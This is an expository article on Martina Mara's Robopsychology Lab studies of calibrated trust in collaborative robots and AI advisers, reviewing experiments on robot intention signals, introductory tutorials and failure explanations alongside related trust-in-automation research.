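# Martina Mara's studies of trust calibration and explainability in human-robot collaboration

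## Calibrated trust and why Mara studies it

Martina Mara is a psychologist who studies how people come to trust robots and artificial intelligence (AI), and what helps them trust these machines to the right degree. She is professor of the psychology of AI and robotics at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) in Austria, where she has led the Robopsychology Lab of the Linz Institute of Technology (LIT) since 2018. Her doctorate dealt with human-like robots, but the lab's work on trust mostly concerns industrial robot arms and AI programs that advise on decisions. Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the machine is, both overall and in the case at hand. People can trust an unreliable machine too much or a reliable one too little, so finding that people trust a machine more does not show that their trust is better calibrated.

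### The robot without a cage

Factories long kept their industrial robots behind barriers because the machines were heavy and could hurt anyone who came near. Mara called these robots "lone workers" in a 2021 interview with Ars Electronica, the Linz arts and technology organisation where she used to work. A collaborative robot, or cobot, works without a barrier. It is light, and its sensors detect people nearby so that it can respond to them. Mara gives the examples of cobots assembling car seats, inspecting packaging and preparing medication alongside employees.

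The cage prevented collisions, and it also meant that workers did not have to guess what the robot would do next. Without the cage, a worker who wants a part from the table has to judge whether the arm is about to reach for the same one. If she trusts the robot too little, she hesitates and double-checks, and the firm gains little from having bought it. If she trusts it too much, she stops watching and misses the moment when it picks up the wrong part or moves somewhere she did not expect.

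Mara said in the same interview that engineers have put a lot of effort into building cobots that can interpret human signals, and much less into giving people a chance to interpret the cobots.

### The argument from predictability

Mara had set out her reasoning a year earlier in *Why your Robot Co-worker Needs a Psychologist* (2020), a short article for ERCIM News, the magazine of a European consortium for informatics and mathematics. She uses the American Psychological Association's definition of trust as one party's confidence that another is reliable and will do what they say they will do. People who depend on another in this way need some idea of how the other will act, so predictability, meaning how well a person can anticipate the other's next action, is a key factor in whether a colleague or a robot seems trustworthy.

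Mara cites two works for this step. *Trust in close relationships* (1985), by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, is a psychological study of couples and other close ties. *Trust in automation* (2004) is a long review in which Lee and See, engineers at the University of Iowa, applied research on trust between people to autopilots, process controllers and similar systems.

On the factory floor, this means that a cobot has to recognise what its human partner is doing and intends to do, and the partner has to be able to read the cobot's state and planned actions just as easily. Mara adds that this matters most where people are vulnerable and have something to lose, such as their safety, money or standing.

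Mara accepts that people learn to predict a robot by working with it, so an employee who has long worked successfully with one robot should trust it more than on the first day. But part of the promise of cobots is that people without special training can use them, and newcomers lack this experience. The robot therefore has to compensate by showing anyone nearby at once which way it will move and which object it will grip. In 2020 it was still an open question which lights, gestures or movements achieve this, and Mara presented it as one to answer by experiment. CoBot Studio, which ran from 2019 to 2022 with funding from the Austrian Research Promotion Agency, brought together roboticists, psychologists, game designers and others to study it.

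The argument is sound, but it doesn't fully account for calibrated trust. Lee and See report that, according to Rempel and colleagues, people base trust on predictability only early in a relationship. Later they base it on dependability, the consistency of the other's behaviour, and finally on faith, a general judgment that the other can be relied on. Being able to predict a robot also doesn't justify depending on it, because its mistakes can be predictable too. A worker who sees from a light that the arm is heading for the left-hand bin can be confident that it will go there, but the part may not belong in that bin.

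Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation. *Performance* is what the machine does and how well it has done it so far, including how predictable it is. *Process* is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. It includes understandability, which is how well a person feels able to make sense of the machine. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. Mara's article is almost entirely about performance, specifically the robot's next movement. It also treats trust as something for the robot's makers to win, and does not discuss workers who trust the robot too much.

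### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as whether a person leaves the autopilot on or overrules it. To connect the two, they use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

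Circumstances often keep people from using a system they trust. An operator may leave it switched off because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether people use it. Lee and See cite a 1993 study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation and then had them monitor an automated system. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 percent of its failures and those with low scores detected 18.7 percent, the opposite of what their scores would suggest.

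Lee and See describe calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They picture it as a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, and the area above it represents overtrust. Lee and See call the area below it distrust, while others, such as Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), call it undertrust. Overtrust tends to lead to *misuse*, when people rely on automation where they should not, and undertrust to *disuse*, when they reject automation that would have served them. Parasuraman and Riley had named both failures in 1997.

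Lee and See describe real cases of too much and too little trust in automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that the automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See also describe trust by its *resolution* and *specificity*, which a single point on the graph can't show. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the automation's capability changes. If a machine goes from excellent to mediocre and its user's trust barely changes, resolution is low. Specificity describes whether trust applies to the whole system or to one of its functions, and whether it follows the machine's long-run record or its performance from moment to moment. An operator who judges a machine's average performance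 accurately can still trust it too much when it is performing badly.

Lee and See trace the idea of calibrated trust to work by Bonnie Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Neville Moray in 1994. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues argued in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (2013), five years before Mara took up her chair in Linz, that trust in robots must be "appropriately calibrated rather than simply maximized". They tied this to the *mental model*, a person's inner picture of how a machine works and will behave. Someone with an accurate picture can give the robot the jobs it does well and keep the rest. On this view, a robot does not need to be perfect as long as people can understand and predict it and know its limits in advance.

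Ososky and colleagues describe an experiment that shows that people can misjudge a machine's reliability. Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001) gave people a diagnostic aid whose reliability dropped from 100 to 80 percent partway through. These people then rated its reliability lower than did others whose aid had been 80 percent reliable throughout. The two aids were by then equally reliable, so at least one group had misjudged. But Ososky and colleagues also cite, as evidence in favour of familiarity, an earlier study of theirs in which people reported more trust in a robot they had watched on video than in one they had only imagined. That result doesn't show whether the robot on the video deserved the extra trust.

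### Ten answers and three users

In an invented example, an AI adviser answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets eight right. Anna, Ben and Clara each decide whether to accept or reject each answer. Anna accepts all ten. Ben accepts four of the right answers and neither of the wrong ones. Clara accepts the eight right answers and rejects the two wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is an error of overtrust, and rejecting a right one is an error of undertrust.

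| User | Answers accepted | Errors of overtrust | Errors of undertrust | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Clara | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Ben, the cautious one, makes fewer correct decisions than Anna, who did not think about the answers. His policy may still be better if acting on a wrong answer can injure someone and rejecting a right one wastes only a minute.

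If all three rate their trust in the adviser on a scale from 1 to 7, and Anna gives it a 7, Ben a 3 and Clara a 5, the average is 5. Three people like Clara would also average 5, but they would make no errors, while this group made six. If the designers then change the adviser's screen and the average rises to about 5.7, the same rise could come from Ben moving from 3 to 5 because he has learned to accept right answers he used to reject, which is a gain, or from Clara moving from 5 to 7 because she now accepts everything, which is a loss.

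How often people accept the advice is a limited guide to how well they judge it. The three accepted 22 of 30 answers, or 73 percent, which is close to the adviser's 80 percent reliability, although only Clara judged well. Clara's own rate could also mislead. If she had accepted six right answers and both wrong ones, she would still have accepted eight out of ten, matching the adviser's reliability, but she would have rejected two right answers and accepted two wrong ones.

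Despite her two errors, accepting every answer is the best Anna can do if she cannot tell a good answer from a bad one and would get fewer than eight right on her own. She may know that the adviser errs one time in five. Her trust is then right overall but wrong in two cases, and she lacks a cue to distinguish those two from the other eight.

To count errors like these, an experimenter needs a machine that is sometimes wrong and a record of how each person responded to each answer. If the machine is never wrong, nobody can accept a wrong answer from it, and any rise in trust will look like an improvement.

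### Mara's aim and the three means

In her 2021 interview with Ars Electronica, Mara said she did not want to create blind trust but "an appropriate degree of informed trust". She drew on a distinction from psychology between an affective route to trust, where people trust a partner who seems friendly, kind and well-meaning, and a cognitive route, where they trust one they judge competent, reliable and predictable. Her lab works on the cognitive route, so it has no interest in cute robots for the workplace. This choice makes sense if calibration is the goal, since designers can put a friendly face on a bad robot as easily as on a good one. But the cognitive route does not guarantee calibration, because clear signals or a fluent explanation can also give people more confidence in a robot than is warranted.

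In her keynote *Un-Magic the Machine!* (2021), Mara said users should understand what purpose a system serves, how it makes its decisions and what it will do next. This comes close to Lee and See's purpose, process and performance. She used the word "calibrating" in the title of a guest lecture on AI and collaborative robots at the University of Ulm in January 2023, according to a JKU list of the CoBot Studio team's talks.

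Mara gave her fullest plan for calibrating trust in a talk to an industry audience, *The Future is Cognitive* (2024). She argued that people without deep technical knowledge often have mystified ideas about AI and robots, and so expect the wrong things of them. She proposed addressing this at two levels. At the macro level, people should learn beforehand why a new technology is being introduced, how it works and where its limits are. At the micro level, the machine should be understandable during the work, for instance by showing how reliable an AI result is or which object a robot arm will go to next. Her stated goal for the macro level is adequate expectations, which is a matter of calibration. But she also recommended such communication because it is closely linked to building trust, which is a different goal, and her lab's experiments have to be read with both in mind.

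More recently Mara has turned to chatbots, where the affective route is hard to avoid. In Ö1's *Generation Z zwischen Robotern und KI* (2026), a radio discussion held in November 2025 and broadcast in August 2026, she and the roboticist Johannes Braumann debated the opportunities and risks of robots and AI for young adults, in light of people's readiness to ascribe humanity to AI. Her JKU profile also lists a public talk in February 2026 on humanised AI and trust in information. In March 2026 she began ExplAIn Together, a two-year project funded by the Austrian Science Fund (FWF). It starts from the observation that people ask chatbots all sorts of questions, whether or not the system is suited to giving reliable answers. About ten people aged 18 to 25 and ten aged 60 or over will help the researchers find out how users think AI works and what needs explaining to them.

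The lab has tested three ways to calibrate people's trust in the robots and AI advisers they work with. The CoBot Studio experiments studied *intention signals*, the lights, gestures or movements by which a robot shows what it is about to do. Other experiments gave people introductory tutorials before they met the machine. The lab also used a mushroom identification app to test whether *explainable AI* (XAI), methods that show users why an AI system gave a particular output, helped people tell the app's good answers from its bad ones.

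## How a robot shows what it will do next

### CoBot Studio and the robot CHIMERA

The CoBot Studio project tested whether signals from a robot help people anticipate its next move, and whether people trust the robot more as a result. JKU led the project from June 2019 to November 2022. Its partners were Joanneum Research, the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), the Ars Electronica Futurelab, the University of Salzburg, and the firms Polycular and Blue Danube Robotics.

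Joanneum Research contributed the robot, CHIMERA. It is a commercial cobot arm (a UR10) with a two-finger gripper, mounted on a mobile platform (a MiR100). CHIMERA has no face, so a person nearby can tell what it will do next only from the arm, the platform and any added lights.

For the first experiment, the team used an exact digital copy of CHIMERA in virtual reality (VR). One reason, according to OFAI's *CoBot Studio* page, is that a person in VR can stand very close to a robot that moves faster than safety rules would allow near people. Mara, Meyer and colleagues (2021) add in *CoBot Studio VR* that researchers can also compare many signals without rebuilding the robot. The drawback is that a virtual arm cannot hurt anyone. Roland Haring of the Futurelab told Ars Electronica that people in a virtual world lull themselves into a sense of security and may behave differently than around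 a real machine. This matters for a study of trust, which by Lee and See's definition involves having something to lose.

### Guessing where the robot is going

According to LIT Robopsychology Lab's *CoBot Studio research games* page, 122 people played the first game between September and November 2020. The game was set in a fictional rubber duck factory and had several small tasks. Mara, Busch and Meyer report the results in *Praxis-Guidelines zur Gestaltung von Mensch-Roboter-Zusammenarbeit* (2022), a German-language guide for industry. The players were 14 to 65 years old, and 100 had no experience with robots, which suits a project about what newcomers can understand at once.

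In the open-space task, CHIMERA moved towards a destination and the player had to guess where it was going. Each player did this six times with one of four versions of the robot, which gave a motor signal, a light signal, both or neither. The team chose the signals based on earlier robotics research and an online pilot study.

The motor signal was an arm movement that showed the distance to the destination. *Teaming with a Robot in Mixed Reality* (Leichtmann, Meneweger and colleagues, 2024) describes such a signal most clearly. The description comes from a later game, for which the team kept the signals that had worked best in the first. As the robot drove, it kept adjusting its elbow joint so that it pointed at its destination. The light signal, which the guidelines show only in a picture, consisted of blue arrows running down the gripper in the packaging task of the same game.

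| Signal | Correct guesses | Average number correct out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | 65% | 3.9 |
| Motor and light | 55% | 3.3 |
| Light | 52% | 3.1 |
| None | 46% | 2.8 |

Players who saw the motor signal guessed correctly about one more time in six than players who saw no signal, but they were still wrong about one time in three. Mara and colleagues report that their guesses were right significantly more often than those of the other groups, and landed closer to the true destination than those of people who saw only the light or no signal. Adding the light to the motor signal made people less accurate. Average distances between guess and destination ranged from 0.56 to 0.98 metres across the four groups.

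People who saw the motor signal were better at predicting the robot, but they did not rate it as more predictable or finish the task faster. Mara argues that predictability builds trust, and this result raises the question of whether trust depends on how well people can predict the robot or on how predictable it feels to them.

### From understanding to trust

People who saw the motor signal, alone or with the light, found the robot and its actions more understandable, and Mara and colleagues write that this indirectly led to significantly higher trust. They were also more willing to use the robot than people who saw only the light or no signal. Differences in understandability and trust could statistically account for this greater willingness.

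The guidelines report higher understandability but state at the end of the same passage that understandability ratings did not differ. The second statement was probably meant to refer to predictability, since the next page gives a null result for perceived predictability. The ratings are shown only as bars on a scale from 1 to 5, without numbers, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were. A journal paper by Busch, Reiterer, Krenn and Mara might clarify this, but JKU's list of project publications gives it as in progress.

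The claim about trust needs a closer look because researchers calculate the signal's indirect effect on trust rather than observe it. In the simplest form of *mediation analysis*, they first estimate how much the signal raises understandability (*a*). Then they estimate how much more trust goes with each extra point of understandability among people who saw the same signal (*b*). The indirect effect is *a* × *b*.

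An experiment gives good evidence for *a*, the signal's effect on understandability. If participants are randomly assigned to see the motor signal or not, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the signal. The evidence for *b*, the effect of understandability on trust, is much weaker because the researchers measured understandability but did not control it. People may have rated the robot as more understandable because they already trusted it. A liking for robots or a run of lucky guesses may also have raised both ratings.

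The indirect effect can be statistically significant even when the motor signal doesn't change average trust. Suppose, in an invented example, that the signal raises understandability by 0.5 points and leaves average trust unchanged. People who like robots give higher ratings on both scales, so within each group an extra point of understandability goes with 0.6 points more trust. The analysis then gives an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points and a direct effect of −0.3 that cancels it out. The guidelines report the indirect effect but no separate test of whether average trust differed between the groups.

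To find out whether understanding produces trust, researchers would have to vary people's understanding independently of the signal. For instance, they could explain the motor signal to half of the people who see it and compare how much the two groups trust the robot.

### Reaching for an object

The same 122 people also did a close-range task in which the robot's arm reached for one of several objects. People often reveal what they are about to pick up by how they turn towards it, and the team applied this to the robot. One group saw the arm's base joint turn towards the object early in the movement, a second saw the gripper do so, and a third saw both. A fourth group saw a conventional movement.

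With the early turn, people could tell significantly sooner which object the arm was going for, and Mara and colleagues found no significant difference in how often they were right. A worker who knows half a second earlier can pull a hand away or reach for a different part. The robot also doesn't have to interrupt its work to give the signal.

The early turn made the robot significantly more understandable, but trust and willingness to use it did not differ significantly. If understanding a robot leads people to trust it, as the open-space result suggests, one would expect some rise in trust here too. There may have been a rise too small to detect with groups of about 30 people, but the close-range task does not support the claim of an indirect effect.

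### Movement, light and words

Mara and colleagues advise firms to choose motor signals over light signals for robots that do not look human. They add that people could confuse a robot's lights with the many other lights and sounds in a factory. The open-space results support this advice for the two signals tested. But the team compared only one design of each kind, and another design, such as a light marking the destination on the floor, might have done better than the light on the robot.

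The results of the packaging task support the advice less strongly. In *It's your turn!*, Krenn, Reinboth and colleagues (2021) analysed video of 124 players in each of two rounds. The robot packed parcels of rubber ducks and then stopped, and the player had to realise that it was their turn. In one group, the arm stopped above the next parcel without giving a signal. In the others, it pointed at the player and then at the parcel, displayed the blue arrows, or did both. In the first round, 91 percent of players packed the parcel in time with no signal, 94 percent with pointing, 91 percent with arrows and 86 percent with both. In the second round, everyone succeeded except three people who saw the combined signal.

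The arrows did mislead people. Of the 16 players in the light group who did not take over at once in the first round, 15 tried to give the parcel to the robot. Krenn and colleagues conclude that pointing was helpful, because players who saw it searched less for other clues and rarely waved the robot on. But pointing drew their attention to the right object without showing them what to do with it, and 18 of the 24 slower players in the pointing group also tried to hand over the parcel, compared with 13 of 25 who saw no signal.

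Lights worked better than movement in a different setting. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people online videos of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and asked what it would do next. People were right about 14 percent of the time with no signal, 44 percent when the robot leaned or gestured, 58 percent with lights, 82 percent with a spoken message and 88 percent with written text. Text and speech were easier to understand because they named the action and the viewers had no factory noise to contend with. Cohen and colleagues also note that they had not optimised the robot's movements. Their ranking is no more general than the one from Linz, but together the two suggest that a signal's design matters more than whether it uses light or motion.

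These viewers also rated their confidence in each guess on a scale from 1 to 7. Without a signal, their confidence averaged about 4.7, although they were nearly always wrong. When the robot leaned or gestured, they were right three times as often, and their confidence fell to about 4.2. Their confidence was therefore better calibrated to their accuracy, though this was confidence in their own guesses, not in the robot. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the signals.

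The effect of a movement may also depend on what it conveys. The motor signal in Linz indicated where the robot would end up, but someone trying to avoid a collision more urgently needs to know the robot's next move. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of people and robots meeting head-on in a hallway, the robot's movement helped coordination more when it showed which side the robot would pass on than when it showed only its final destination.

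Mara and colleagues go further and recommend making a robot's signals and movements as human-like as possible, because people seem to read robots the way they read each other. Their data do not fully support this. The close-range task showed that one cue borrowed from human movement helps when it comes early, but it did not compare more and less human-like versions of the arm's movement. The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, is more cautious. It cites evidence that people respond faster and more accurately to human-like robot movements in pick-and-place work, but generally advises designers to leave out human-like features that do not serve the task. Such features can irritate people, or make a robot seem less reliable, when it cannot do what they imply.

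### Robot eyes that mislead

The Linz team varied the signals the robot gave but not the robot's reliability, so higher trust in one group does not show that the group's trust was better calibrated. Two psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin tested signals that were sometimes wrong.

In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025) used Sawyer, a one-armed cobot with a screen. The arm moved to one of six coloured squares, and 42 people had to pick the target square on a tablet as early as they could. A third of them saw stylised eyes on the screen looking at the target, a third saw arrows, and a third saw no cue. In two trials midway through, the eyes or arrows indicated the wrong square.

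The cues had no significant effect on trust or on how fast people predicted the target, although people who saw the eyes looked at the right square earlier than those without a cue. Nobody had told the participants what the cues meant. Of the 28 who saw eyes or arrows, 20 said they had never used them or had used them only sometimes, and only 9 noticed that the cues had been wrong. Trust rose in all three groups after the block with the misleading cues, so a rating taken then would have looked like a success even though the robot had just given false information.

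For *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (2026), Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch told participants that the cues showed where the arm would go, made the directions easier to distinguish, and demonstrated the movements beforehand. They ran the experiment twice, with 42 new people each time. This time the eyes helped. Just before the misleading trials, people who saw them picked the right square 893 milliseconds sooner than people without a cue in the first study, and 722 milliseconds sooner in the second. The movement took six seconds. People who saw arrows were between the other two groups in speed, and they were not significantly faster than people without a cue in either study.

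This time, 25 of the 28 people who saw cues in the first study noticed the errors, as did 22 of 28 in the second. In the next six trials the cues were right again, but people shown eyes or arrows took longer to answer than before, and the eyes no longer gave a significant advantage. Participants also looked longer at the arm itself, apparently waiting to see where it was going.

Trust followed a similar pattern. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with the first study's results before the slash and the second's after it.

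| Cue | After 12 correct trials | After the block with two misleading trials | After 12 more correct trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3.75 / 3.82 | 2.36 / 2.54 | 3.39 / 3.36 |
| Arrows | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3.18 / 3.14 | 3.93 / 3.93 |
| None | 3.75 / 3.64 | 3.89 / 3.79 | 3.96 / 3.64 |

Before the errors, trust had grown no more with cues than without them, even though the eyes made the robot's movements quicker to predict. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument that predictability builds trust, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of 14. The small groups are also a reason for caution about the recovery in trust at the end. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch describe trust as restored in the second study because it no longer differed significantly from its level before the errors, but with the eyes it was still about 0.4 points lower in both studies.

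The drop in trust was in the right direction, since the cues had proved less reliable than people thought, but it is harder to judge whether it was the right size. By then the robot's eyes had been correct in 24 of 26 trials, yet people trusted it much less than other participants trusted a robot that gave no hints. That could be undertrust, or it could be sensible, because a false hint may lead a worker to reach for the wrong place, while a worker whose robot gives no hints can still watch its arm. A rating from 1 to 5 cannot settle this, because no particular score corresponds to a cue that is right 92 percent of the time.

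People's behavior is more informative. Those who had noticed the cue was wrong relied on it less and checked it against the arm, then made faster predictions again as it kept being right. However, the comparisons of prediction times cover only the six trials before the two misleading ones and the six after, so they do not show how many people followed the eyes to the wrong square. That count would have been the most direct measure of overtrust.

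## What people are told before they meet the machine

In the Berlin experiments with the cobot Sawyer, people made better use of the robot's eyes after the experimenters made the eyes clearer, explained what they meant and demonstrated them. A short introduction could help newcomers in a factory in the same way. The CoBot Studio team tested this by comparing two tutorials, to see whether the longer one led people to trust the robot more or understand it better.

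### How a mental model forms

People form a mental model of a robot before they first work with it, based on advertisements, manuals, the robot's looks and what others tell them. They revise this model once they see the robot in action.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies in a paper also titled *Trust in Automation* and distinguished three layers of trust. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances and the person's state at the time. *Learned trust* comes from what the person knows about the particular system. Initial learned trust rests on what they know before they use it, and dynamic learned trust depends on how it performs while they use it.

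*The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) describes the move from initial to dynamic trust as a loop. A person starts with beliefs about how reliable, competent and predictable the system is, and trusts it accordingly. They then compare what it does with what they expected and adjust their beliefs, which changes their trust. At first the beliefs are vague and new information can change them quickly, but they become more stable with use.

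Experience corrects a mental model only where it tests that model. Suppose a worker has heard that a cobot stops for people and assumes that it also stops for cardboard boxes. Months of smooth work will not correct her assumption if no box ever gets in the robot's way. She trusts the robot too much on this point, and one sentence when she was introduced to it could have prevented that.

Körber, Baseler and Bengler showed in 2018 that what people are told beforehand can matter a great deal. Forty people took a 17-minute motorway drive in a car that drove itself but sometimes needed them to take over. Beforehand, everyone saw a video in which the system drove perfectly, and one group also saw a scene that reminded them of its limits. This group reported less trust and spent more time looking at the road or the instruments. When drivers had to take over to avoid an obstacle, those who had not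 seen the reminder took 1.2 seconds longer on average, and six of them hit it, compared with none in the other group.

Lower trust was more appropriate in that emergency. But the drivers who saw the reminder may have been more watchful throughout, so the result does not show that they could tell when they would need to intervene. General watchfulness may be the most a warning can achieve when a hazard comes without notice.

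### Two tutorials for one robot

In *Teaming with a Robot in Mixed Reality*, Leichtmann, Mara and their colleagues varied how much people learned in the introduction about communicating with the robot, rather than about its limits. The experiment took place at the Ars Electronica Center in Linz, in a room with 3D projections of an underwater landscape, 16 by 9 metres, on the floor and one wall. Players moved through the landscape with CHIMERA, this time the real machine. Of the 68 people who played, the researchers analysed data from 61, after excluding those who felt sick, answered carelessly or ran into technical errors.

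The basic tutorial lasted 55 seconds, and 31 of the 61 people saw it. It covered safety, the robot's speed, the reach of its arm and the distance it keeps from people. The other 30 saw a longer version, lasting 3 minutes and 30 seconds, which also explained the robot's lights and gestures and showed how to get its attention or call it over.

Everyone then played three games. In the first, the player and robot collected ten pieces of algae. Only the player could reveal a piece's colour. The player picked up the blue pieces and the robot the red ones, so each sometimes had to call the other over. In the second game, the player placed algae in front of the robot for analysis, then threw them into the hatch of the right colour. In each of the third game's five rounds, the robot carried a capsule towards one of three hatches while pointing at it with its elbow, and the player had to guess which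 hatch it was.

Before the tutorial, right after it, and again after the games, participants rated their trust in the robot, their willingness to work with it, and their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence in their ability to work with it. They also rated the tutorial right after seeing it, and after the games they rated how understandable the robot was. The system recorded how long each game took.

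People rated the longer tutorial much higher for qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. It averaged about 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the basic one about 4. The averages lay almost one and a half standard deviations apart (*d* = 1.46). Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in trust, willingness to work with the robot, how understandable they found it or how long they took.

Completion time was a rough measure of whether people understood the robot, especially because the experimenters noticed players stopping to look at the underwater scenery. The share of hatches players guessed correctly would have measured this more directly. Leichtmann and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect the tutorial's effect.

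Self-efficacy did change differently in the two groups. Before the tutorials, the basic-tutorial group happened to have significantly higher self-efficacy, but by the end of the games the difference was gone. Leichtmann and colleagues suggest that the longer tutorial may have helped its viewers catch up. But a gap that arises by chance often shrinks at the next measurement anyway, so this is weak evidence that the longer tutorial helped.

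### Why trust rose

Trust was significantly higher after the tutorials than before them, and stayed at about that level through the games. Leichtmann and colleagues argue that a tutorial "in general (independent of content) did have an effect". The experiment cannot show this, because everyone saw a tutorial and there was no group without one for comparison. Trust ratings could also have risen between the first two measurements because people had stood near a robot that did nothing alarming, had got used to an unfamiliar room, or were answering the same questions again.

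A third group could have spent the same few minutes beside the robot watching an unrelated film. If their trust had risen as much, the information in the tutorials would not have caused the increase.

Leichtmann and colleagues offer three explanations for why trust then held steady. The tutorials may have given people accurate expectations that the games confirmed, trust may have gone up and down and ended where it began, or the change may have been too small to detect. Only the first would indicate calibration. To test that explanation, the team would have needed to make the robot more reliable for some players than for others and check whether trust varied with reliability.

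The team had already compared a richer and a more basic tutorial in virtual reality, with 42 people and the digital copy of CHIMERA. Mara and colleagues report in their guidelines that trust rose during the interaction among people who had seen the richer tutorial and tended to fall among the others. In the mixed-reality experiment, the team tried to replicate this study with a physical robot, but the difference in trust did not reappear.

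The VR result may have been due to chance, since each group was small. The players in the two experiments also differed. Those in VR were 29 years old on average and 10 of the 42 had experience with robots, while those who met the real machine averaged 35 and only 6 of the 61 had such experience. The guidelines for firms nonetheless state that tutorials can improve understanding of robots and trust in them. Together, the two experiments better support a more modest claim, that people appreciate a detailed introduction.

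### What the players could not tell

The team interviewed 37 players straight after the games, and their accounts help explain why the longer tutorial made so little difference. When the robot did not react to a gesture, players often could not tell whether it was still processing, had missed the gesture because they stood too far away or held their hand at the wrong height, or was waiting for something else. People who had seen the basic tutorial reported more of this uncertainty, but those who had learned the gestures reported some too.

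Even when the robot came over, some players wondered whether it would have come anyway, and a few suspected it was acting at random. Others stepped out of its way because they did not know whether it could recognise people. One pleaded with it, "Please understand me". Several looked for a pattern in the order of the hatches instead of watching where the arm pointed.

Players mostly dealt with this by trial and error. They tried different hand movements, and once they believed one worked, they kept using it. This is a reasonable way to learn, but it can produce a false mental model. Someone who waves just as the robot happens to turn towards them may conclude that waving steers it, and then wrongly trust it to come when they wave. Players also puzzled over lights at the robot's base, which only showed whether it was moving or standing still. Leichtmann and colleagues therefore recommend that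 tutorials explain such details if people are likely to misread them, or that designers make them less conspicuous.

Players can learn the right gesture from a tutorial, but to know whether the robot has just seen it, they need an immediate response from the robot, such as a nod of the arm. This result fits well with Mara's later distinction between informing people beforehand and making the machine understandable during the work. Leichtmann and colleagues also suggest letting people practise the gestures in the tutorial, since many of the players' questions were about exactly how to perform them.

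### Warning people about errors

The guidelines recommend that tutorials give people realistic expectations and tell them in advance about the robot's limits and likely sources of error. The tutorial experiments compared more and less information about signals and gestures, so this advice about calibration does not come from them. It has more direct support from the driving study by Körber and colleagues and the second experiment by Kraus and colleagues.

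In that experiment, 47 people used a self-driving car in a simulator. About half learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse its sensors and trigger an emergency "safe mode". They also went through such a malfunction during practice. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. The warning did not significantly lower trust before the main drive. Trust averaged 5.19 out of 7 among those who had been warned and 5.33 among the rest.

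Some people in each group then experienced a malfunction. Among those without the warning, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then recovered to 5.55 after more driving without errors. The drop from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who had been warned was not significant. It makes sense that a malfunction barely changes people's trust if they have already allowed for one.

These groups had only 11 and 12 members, and the researchers tested the drop within each group but did not compare the two drops directly. They also cannot say whether the explanation or the practice made the difference. They report trust but not how well people supervised the car, so the result does not show that the warning made anyone safer. Körber's drivers trusted the car less after a reminder of its limits, while Kraus's did not, possibly because they had also learned, and seen for themselves, that the car went into a safe mode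 when it malfunctioned.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues for combining the two in "capability onboarding", structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. It also recommends judging calibration more by what people do than by what they say about their trust. A cobot tutorial of this kind might show a worker the arm missing a badly placed part, then record whether she checks such parts later.

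Firms can also explain an error after it happens. In *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) had 39 people fetch packages with a cobot in a virtual warehouse. Each person completed two tasks without a failure and four in which the cobot's gripper did not work or the cobot knocked over a shelf. After half of the failures, a screen explained what had happened and what to do next. Trust averaged 4.04 on a scale from 1 to 6 after the tasks without a failure. The table shows the averages after the failures.

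| Failure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper does not work | 2.79 | 2.93 |
| Cobot knocks over a shelf | 2.35 | 2.76 |

The explanation raised trust significantly, but only by about 0.3 points on average, roughly a fifth of the drop caused by the failures. It is also unclear whether trust should have risen. The cobot had stopped working in both cases, and a message on a screen did not make it more reliable. More trust would be justified only if the message gave people good reason to think that the fault was rare or easy to fix.

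People's expectations may influence how they take such an explanation. In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) showed viewers a two-minute video of a robot working either flawlessly or badly in a restaurant, to raise or lower their expectations. The viewers then watched it fail at a new task. With Furhat, a robot with an expressive projected face, explaining the failure improved viewers' opinions, especially if they had expected little. With Pepper, a humanoid whose face does not move, an explanation hardly helped. The study collected ratings from people watching online, so it does not show whether anyone would have relied on the robot more sensibly.

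### Whether the players stand for workers

About 82 percent of participants in the mixed-reality experiment had a university degree, and 90 percent had never interacted with a manufacturing robot. They played in a museum, which probably attracted people interested in art and technology. In the study by Glawe and colleagues, only three of the 39 participants worked in production.

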